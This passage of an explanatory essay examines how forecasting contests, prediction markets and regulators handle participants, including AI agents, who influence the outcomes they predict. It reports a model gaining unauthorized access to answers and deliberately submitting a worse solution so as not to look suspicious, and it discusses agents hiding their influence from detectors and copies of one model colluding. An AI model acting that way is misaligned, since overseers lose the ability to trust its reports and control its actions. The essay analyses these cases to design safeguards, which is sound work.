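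The company can measure the joint effect by switching off both agents for a random set of trucks, but it still has to decide how much of that effect to attribute to each agent. If it penalizes each agent for the whole shift of 0.4, a λ of 0.4 is enough. If it divides the shift equally, two agents acting together would lose only 0.08 each with λ at 0.4, so λ has to be 0.8.

An agent's effect is harder to measure and penalize when many agents each contribute a little. Suppose forty agents each raise the chance of the outcome by 0.01 and together move it from 0.5 to 0.9. The company would need about 39,000 shipments per group to detect the first agent's contribution, but only about 17 to detect all forty together. If each agent pays only for its own 0.01 but gains 0.16 from the joint shift, λ has to be 16 to deter them as a group. Charging each agent for the whole shift allows a lower λ, but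 an agent that did nothing would then pay for what the other 39 did.

### Warnings and hidden influence

A penalty on influence can discourage useful warnings. In the earlier dispatcher example, an accurate warning cut a truck's chance of being late from 0.8 to 0.1 and earned the agent 0.42. At a λ of 1, the penalty would subtract 0.7, leaving the agent with −0.28. If it instead reported a 0.4 chance of delay, too low to alarm the dispatcher, it would earn 0.68 with no penalty. The hospital warnings that reduced deaths would also count as influence. Krueger and colleagues consider this kind of influence desirable in a collision alarm, which makes its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid crashes.

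The company could exempt the report's influence on the outcome by using the baseline in which the agent publishes its forecast but has no tools. That would avoid penalizing warnings, but it would also exempt self-fulfilling forecasts.

Language models show a similar trade-off between harm and help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do coding favors for one another that risked harming an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced the rate of harm among risky favors from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. But the share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same 7 percentage points.

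An agent penalized for detected influence also has a reason to avoid detection, as the apple-collecting agent did when it faced a penalty for tampering. If a shipping agent switches from emails to phone calls and the company's detection rate falls from one case in four to one in twenty, the λ needed to deter the same shift rises from 1.6 to 8.

Models have already behaved in ways that could defeat such a detector. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Models can also recognize tests of reward-seeking. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code in the style users preferred.

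Randomized comparisons are harder to evade because they measure arrivals instead of looking for particular actions. But if the agent can tell which trucks belong to the experiment, it can influence only the others. The company can hide the assignments where possible and keep a separate test that affects neither the agent's pay nor its training. Even that test becomes less reliable if the company discards every version of the agent that fails it, because repeated selection also favors versions that hide their influence well.

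## Eligibility, question selection and disqualification in tournaments and markets

An organizer that can't measure influence reliably can refuse to pay anyone who has it. The shipping company could bar dispatchers and the carrier's staff from a forecasting contest about its trucks. Those employees could still delay a truck, but they wouldn't win anything for it. The company wouldn't have to estimate what would have happened without them, but it would have to identify everyone who can affect the event.

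Rules against causing the outcomes one is paid to predict differ greatly between tournaments and prediction markets. Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments with cash prizes. Kalshi and Polymarket US (Polymarket's American exchange) let people trade event contracts, which usually pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US federal agency, regulates both exchanges.

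### Choosing which questions to list

Some questions invite manipulation whatever the entry rules are. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 contracts and can raise one truck's chance of being on time from 0.5 to 0.9 with an email. The company has 1,000 trucks on the road, each with an even chance. What the email is worth depends on what the contract asks:

| Each contract pays | Agent's average gain from one email |
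|---|---|
| $1 if this truck is on time | $400 |
| $1 if more than half of the 1,000 trucks are on time | About $10 |
| The share of the 1,000 trucks that are on time, in dollars | $0.40 |

In the second case, the email changes the result only if the other 999 trucks leave this one to decide it, which happens about 2.5 percent of the time. Pooling protects the market against a dispatcher who controls one truck, but it does little against an agent that can email the carrier about all 1,000 trucks, because that agent gains $400 on the third contract too.

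In March 2026, CFTC staff reminded exchanges that US law allows them to list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation", according to InGame, a news outlet that covers the betting industry. The staff warned that contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group may be easy to manipulate, and mentioned sports contracts in particular. A bet on one player's injury or one referee's call fits that description much better than a bet on who wins the league.

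The bets on words in Coinbase's earnings call fit it too, since the chief executive could settle them by reading out a list. In September 2026 CFTC staff took a firmer position on such "mention markets". They presume that contracts on whether a person will say a word or attend an event are open to manipulation, and they expect a stronger case than usual before an exchange lists one, as Tupikova reports in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (2026). The warning also covers bets on whether someone will interact with another person, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. A month earlier, the agency's chair had wrongly said that US-regulated exchanges didn't offer contracts like those a former teleprompter operator for President Trump had traded, as O'Boyle (2026) reported.

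Exchanges do much of this screening themselves, because they can list a contract after certifying that it complies with the law. At Kalshi, the markets department chooses the contracts and drafts their rules, according to InGame. In July 2026 CFTC staff objected to certifications that use one broad template to cover many possible contracts. Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026) describes the practice. Templates are poorly suited to this screening because a question such as "Will this truck arrive by Friday?" may be reasonable for a truck in a large fleet but bad for one whose driver is betting.

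The rule that the CFTC approved on December 4, 2026 deals mainly with a different concern, the subject matter of contracts. Federal law lets the agency prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct if they are contrary to the public interest. A 2024 proposal would have banned all such contracts. The new rule replaces that approach with a two-step review, as Gayed explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). The agency first decides whether a contract "involves" one of the listed activities, which it now does only if something that happens in that activity determines the settlement. If so, the agency weighs the public interest instead of banning the contract automatically. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

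By that definition, a bet on the words in an earnings call involves none of the five activities, even though one person controls the result. A bet on a war would get a review even if no trader could affect the fighting. So an organizer worried about influence needs the manipulation requirement more than the new review. PTG, a group of trading firms, had urged the agency to start its reviews with contract designs that resist manipulation and settlement data that anyone can verify (PTG, 2026).

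### Deciding who may enter

Metaculus's general competition rules, last modified in June 2025, exclude its employees, its partners' employees, and their immediate families and households. Metaculus also decides how every question resolves "at its sole discretion", so an employee who entered could influence how a question resolves without affecting the event. The exclusion removes the reward for doing so. But the general rules do not exclude people who take part in the events, so a trucking company's dispatcher could enter a contest about the company's trucks.

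Kalshi blocks many more people, some before they can open an account. Kalshi's *Who is Screened or Blocked from Trading?* lists members of Congress, judges, senior officials and their families. For election markets, the exchange also bars people who count votes, paid staff of presidential campaigns, and employees of major polling organizations and of the news decision desks that call the results. Sports leagues send lists of athletes, coaches, referees and equipment managers to a contractor, IC360, which compares them with the names of new customers. Customers whose names match cannot trade in markets on their sport.

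An older Kalshi document applies the same idea to the record by barring employees of each "source agency", the organization whose data settle a contract. These agencies include the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes US inflation figures, and the academy that awards the Oscars. At the shipping company, the equivalent employee would be the clerk who keeps the scanner log.

These lists work best for groups that keep a roster. A basketball league can list its referees, but nobody can list everyone who could persuade a truck driver to stop for lunch. A list of weather service employees wouldn't include a stranger who walked up to the sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport.

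### What the rules ban

Entrants who pass the screening must also follow rules of conduct. The table compares Metaculus's general rules with Kalshi's *Insider Trading Prohibitions* and Polymarket US's *Market Integrity*, which summarize the two exchanges' rulebooks.

| | Metaculus | Kalshi | Polymarket US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over the event | No specific ban | Bars trading by anyone with any influence, direct or indirect | Bars trading by anyone whose influence is sufficient to affect the outcome |
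| Inside information | No specific ban | Bars trading by anyone in a position to get important unpublished information | Bars trading on confidential information if doing so breaches a duty to someone else |
| Acting through others | One entry per person, no shared accounts | Bars trading for another person | Bars trading at the direction of someone with influence |

Metaculus can remove an entrant who "has cheated", but its general rules don't define cheating. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) includes terms of use with a list of banned conduct. The list includes harassment, copying data from the site and reverse engineering, but not changing an outcome. An entrant who hurried a truck to change an outcome could argue that the rules allowed it, and another entrant could just as reasonably call it cheating.

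The omission matters little when the questions are about inflation or foreign elections and the prizes are small. The Bridgewater contest spread $25,000 over as many as 250 prizes, or about $100 each. The omission would matter a great deal in a company's contest about its own deliveries. The Bridgewater contest also scored entrants by how much more accurate they were than the others. Under such a score, an entrant gains most by influencing the outcome secretly, as the predictor did when it emailed the carrier without telling its rival.

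The two exchanges set different limits on influence. Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z), which Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) reprints, applies "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Taken literally, that bars every voter from every election market. Yet one of Kalshi's examples allows a private citizen to trade after watching the crowd at a polling place, so the exchange evidently reads the rule more narrowly than its wording suggests, and traders have to guess how narrowly.

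Polymarket US avoids that problem by asking whether the influence is sufficient to affect the outcome, but this wording makes the rule hard to apply to small contributions. In the earlier example, forty agents each raise an event's chance by 0.01 and together move it from 0.5 to 0.9. Each could plausibly say that its own influence wasn't sufficient. Kalshi's wording covers all forty, though the exchange would have to identify them to enforce it.

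Rule 5.17(z) also leaves a gap because it forbids people with influence to enter a trade but does not cover people who gain influence after they have bought. An agent could buy 1,000 contracts on Monday, receive an email account on Tuesday and use it to hurry the truck on Wednesday. Kalshi's general ban on manipulative trading might still apply, but the exchange would then have to show manipulation, which the influence rule was meant to make unnecessary. An organizer can close the gap by also requiring entrants to report new influence and either sell their contracts or stop forecasting.

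Suppose a candidate mentions to a friend that she will drop out, and the friend buys contracts without being asked to. Kalshi bars the friend from trading on this inside information. It is less clear whether Polymarket US's rules forbid the trade. The candidate didn't direct it, and the rule against using tips covers information from someone who owed a duty of confidence to somebody else. A candidate may owe nobody such a duty about her own plans.

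### Knowing, causing and altering the record

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two risks that people often call insider trading. A trader may misuse confidential information or bet on an event that he or she can influence. Tampering with the record is a third kind of conduct, and enforcement so far has treated the three very differently.

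In one federal case, the authorities allege that an Army soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, used classified information to trade on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In another, they allege that a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, used internal search data to trade on the company's "Year in Search" rankings. Akin Gump explains that the charges rest on the claim that each man took information in breach of a duty to its source. Knowing something that other traders don't is not enough, since, as Levin and colleagues point out, the main federal rule against fraud in these markets imposes no general duty to reveal what one knows.

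That theory doesn't work when people bet on themselves, because they aren't stealing information about their own plans from anyone. In February 2026, former congressman George Santos traded contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. According to the CFTC's order, as Akin Gump summarizes it, he started buying "Yes" contracts on February 12. Ten days later he asked his followers which suit he should wear to the speech. The price rose sharply, and he sold at a profit. The next day he posted that the trip had become a nightmare, then posted a video insisting he would be there. About 40 minutes after the video, he began buying "No" contracts. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching from an airport, and sold those contracts at a profit too.

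Santos settled on July 31, 2026, in the CFTC's first case alleging manipulation of a prediction market. He gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid a penalty of the same size and accepted a three-year trading ban. He sold both positions before the contracts settled, so he could profit from swings in people's expectations whether or not he went. He couldn't have gained from those swings in a forecasting contest that scores forecasts only against the final outcome.

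Kalshi fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and a candidate for the US Senate in Virginia $6,229.30, and suspended each for five years, because they had traded on their own races. The exchange did not have to show that either candidate had done anything to change the result.

Some suspected cases of tampering with the record, such as the Paris weather case, have not been clearly resolved. Bans on traders offer limited protection against tampering, since anyone who can reach a poorly guarded sensor can change the record. The organizer can protect the result better by basing it on several independent sensors. If it uses the median of three, a false reading from one can't push the result outside the range of the other two.

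No eligibility rule would have stopped the Coinbase stunt either. Rule 5.17(z) would bar a chief executive from betting on his own words at Kalshi, but it can't stop him from saying them. Whether he says them for fun, for publicity or for a friend, people who bet honestly on what he would normally say lose their money.

### Proving a breach

Santos's case required evidence about the timing of his posts and trades, because federal rules against manipulation cover intentional or reckless conduct. A ban on trading by people with influence is much easier to enforce, because the exchange only has to show who the trader is, what the trader could affect and that the trader placed a bet. It doesn't have to show that the trader used the influence, or run a randomized comparison that takes hundreds of shipments.

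Kalshi describes its procedure step by step:

1. Its own systems and outside contractors look for suspicious trades.
2. The exchange freezes the account, so the trader can't withdraw money.
3. Staff collect trading records, customer details and public information, and usually interview the trader.
4. If they find reasonable cause to believe that the trader broke a rule, a disciplinary process begins, which may include formal charges and a hearing.
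5. If they suspect a crime, they refer the case to law enforcement.

This can go quickly when the trader is a public figure. The California candidate admitted knowing that the trades broke the rules, according to a CFTC account issued in February 2026 and republished by Mondo Visione. Exchanges also start some federal cases. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) describes one in which the exchange spotted the trading, investigated it and referred it to the CFTC.

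Metaculus has a much lower standard of proof. It can remove an entrant it "believes" has cheated, even as late as the announcement of the winners. A small organizer may need that freedom, because it can't hold hearings over a $100 prize or foresee every way to cheat. But an honest entrant who made a surprising forecast for good reasons has no right to a hearing under these rules, and unusual accuracy alone doesn't show whether an entrant was skilled or influenced the outcome.

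All of these procedures depend on knowing who the entrant is. Metaculus may ask prize winners for proof of identity and requires tax forms before it pays them, so an entrant may be able to use a false name until then. Tupikova reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) that a CFTC rule approved in November 2026 will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. Polymarket's offshore market is harder to police because a blockchain wallet has an address rather than a name. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) notes that most of Polymarket's trading takes place offshore, and that the company has applied its ban on betting by people with influence over the outcome to both of its venues since March 2026.

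Even a verified name shows only who opened the account. If a dispatcher asks a cousin to bet, the exchange sees a customer with no apparent connection to the carrier. It would need messages, payments or a confession to link the bet to the dispatcher.

### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

Taking back the profits doesn't deter anyone who might escape detection. A trader who gains G when undetected, and returns G and pays a fine F when caught, comes out ahead on average unless the chance of getting caught is at least

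G / (G + F).

Santos gave up about $17,500 and paid another $17,500. Leaving aside the ban and his legal costs, a trade with that gain and penalty is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below one half. The California candidate returned $246.36 and paid a further $2,000. That penalty was a stronger deterrent relative to the gain, since such a trade would be profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught were below about 11 percent.

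If an exchange catches one offender in four, then to deter offenders it has to take back the profit and also impose a fine of three times that amount. For Santos, the fine would have been about $52,500. Suspensions add to the deterrent, but they mostly deter people who expect to earn a lot from future trading, and have little effect on a politician who wants to make one bet.

Disqualification from a tournament is a weak deterrent, because the offender loses the prize and usually pays nothing more. Suppose an entrant expects to win $100 honestly and $500 by influencing the events. Cheating pays more on average unless the organizer would catch it at least 80 percent of the time. Organizers can't easily fine people who entered for free, so they have to rely on choosing questions that entrants can't influence, or on keeping the prizes small.

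### What happens to everyone else's forecasts

An organizer that finds someone manipulated an event can let the outcome stand and disqualify only the offender, but this leaves the rankings distorted. Suppose a truck has a 0.2 chance of being on time and an entrant secretly makes sure that it is. Another entrant who carefully estimated the chance and reported 0.2 gets 0.36 under the quadratic score, though the same report would have averaged 0.84 without the interference. A careless entrant who reported 0.5 gets 0.75 and so outscores the careful one.

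Metaculus can annul a question, so that nobody gets a score for it. This protects careful forecasters from losing points undeservedly, but it denies credit to anyone who had found useful information. In a tournament, annulment also helps the leader, because the others have one fewer question on which to catch up.

Annulment can also give traders a reason to interfere. Suppose one trader pays $0.20 for a contract that a truck will be on time, and another pays $0.80 for the opposite side. The truck reaches the city limits early, and the price of the first contract rises to $0.90. If the exchange then voids the market and refunds both traders, the first loses $0.70 in value and the second recovers $0.70. The second trader would therefore gain from any breach serious enough to void the market, including one he stages himself. Settling at the last price before the interference would remove most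 of this incentive, provided the organizer knows when the interference began.

An organizer's discretion over outcomes may also have limits. Metaculus keeps the right to re-resolve questions if it made a mistake, but as a general policy it doesn't change prizes it has already announced. An honest entrant who lost a prize to a manipulator may therefore get nothing if the manipulation is discovered after the announcement. US exchanges also have a regulator above them. In July 2026 Kalshi adopted an emergency rule, explained in its *DCM Notice of Market Emergency and Emergency Rule Filing* (2026). The CFTC (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to fulfill the trades in question under its normal practices. An exchange that plans to void manipulated markets should therefore write the procedure into the contract before anyone trades.

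### Shutting out the people who know most

Eligibility rules can also exclude the best forecasters. The dispatcher who can delay a truck is often the person who knows where it is. If the company bars the dispatcher from forecasting, it removes a reason for sabotage but also loses that information.

The exchanges try to distinguish permitted trades from forbidden ones by how the trader got the information. Polymarket US lets someone time the rehearsal of the national anthem from a park before a game and trade on the result, but it bars trading by a halftime dancer who learned the playlist under a confidentiality agreement. An amateur meteorologist may trade on a private forecasting model. Kalshi bars a poll worker from trading after noticing a high turnout of young voters, but allows a passerby who notices it to trade.

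These distinctions matter less inside a company, because the dispatcher's confidentiality agreement with the company is no reason for the company to refuse the dispatcher's information.

The company could pay the dispatcher a flat fee for the truck's location and show it to every entrant before they forecast. The dispatcher would then have no stake in the truck's arrival, and the forecasts would still reflect where the truck is. PTG similarly called fair access to relevant information a precondition of market quality. However, a flat fee gives the dispatcher no reason to check the location carefully, so this works best for facts that the company can verify.

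### Rules for AI entrants

Under Metaculus's general rules, bots can't win prizes unless a competition specifically allows it. People may use AI tools if the forecasts they submit reflect their own decisions and understanding. The rules for a student contest that Metaculus ran with the RAND Corporation in 2025 ban bots and automation altogether (Metaculus, 2025). Such rules are hard to enforce because a student who copies a model's answers by hand looks much like one who read them and agreed.

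Metaculus also runs tournaments for bots only. Its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* offered $58,000 in spring 2026. The rules bar humans from taking part in the forecasting, require each bot to post its reasoning, and allow each user only one bot that is eligible for prizes. Bot makers must share their code or a description of how the bot works, and let Metaculus staff inspect the code.

Limiting each user to one bot prevents anyone from guaranteeing a perfect score by entering many bots. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone with 1,024 bots could have each report certainty in a different set, and one would get every question right. The limit doesn't prevent 1,024 different users from entering copies of the same model, although they would have to coordinate to get the same result.

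Code inspection is the most useful of these safeguards against influence because it can show what a bot is able to do. A bot that only searches the web and submits a number has few ways to affect an outcome. An email account gives it many more, and an inspector can see the account in the code even if the bot has never used it. But a bot's judgement often comes from a commercial model run by another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which both supplied free access to their models for the tournament. The inspector can read the request that the bot sends to the model but cannot see how the model arrives at its answer.

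Metaculus's rule against having a human in the loop helps it measure what bots can do by themselves, but it also means that nobody reviews a bot's actions beforehand. This hardly matters for bots that can only forecast. If a company copied the rule for agents with email accounts, it would remove the person most likely to notice a strange message to the carrier.

Exchanges write their rules on the assumption that a person or firm holds each account. Polymarket US's *PMUS Participant Agreement* (2025) is for natural persons only, and companies have to sign up separately. An AI agent is neither a person nor a company, so its operator has agreed to the rules and can be fined. Polymarket US also requires participants to supervise their authorized users. This gives the operator a reason to watch the agent, but the operator may not know everything it has done.

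One party can also influence an outcome while others profit from it. Suppose twenty people each run a copy of the same model, and each copy spends $100 on contracts that a truck will be on time, at $0.50 apiece. Another copy works for the carrier and decides which trucks to load first. If it raises the truck's chance of being on time from 0.5 to 0.9, the twenty operators gain a total of $1,600 on average, or $80 each, although none of them can influence the truck and the carrier has no bet. A limit on each account's stake wouldn't prevent this, since every position is small.

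The copy at the carrier has no obvious reason to do this, because it earns nothing. It might do so if it expected its copies to do the same for it, or if training had given the model a general preference for making its forecasts come true. The developer could also hold a position, on the same exchange or another. Metaculus excludes partners' employees, which might cover staff at a developer that supplies free model access, if the developer counts as a partner, but the rule would not exclude the developer's models.

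An organizer could apply the influence rule to AI systems as well as people. Operators would have to declare which model each agent runs on, what tools it has and what other agents and positions they control, and the organizer would treat everything under one operator's control as a single entrant. An agent would be ineligible for any question whose outcome another of its operator's agents could affect. This would cover a company that runs both a forecasting agent and a dispatching agent, but not twenty unrelated entrants and a carrier that happen to use the same model. To cover them, the organizer would have to ask the developer where its models are used, which the developer may not know and its customers may not want to reveal.
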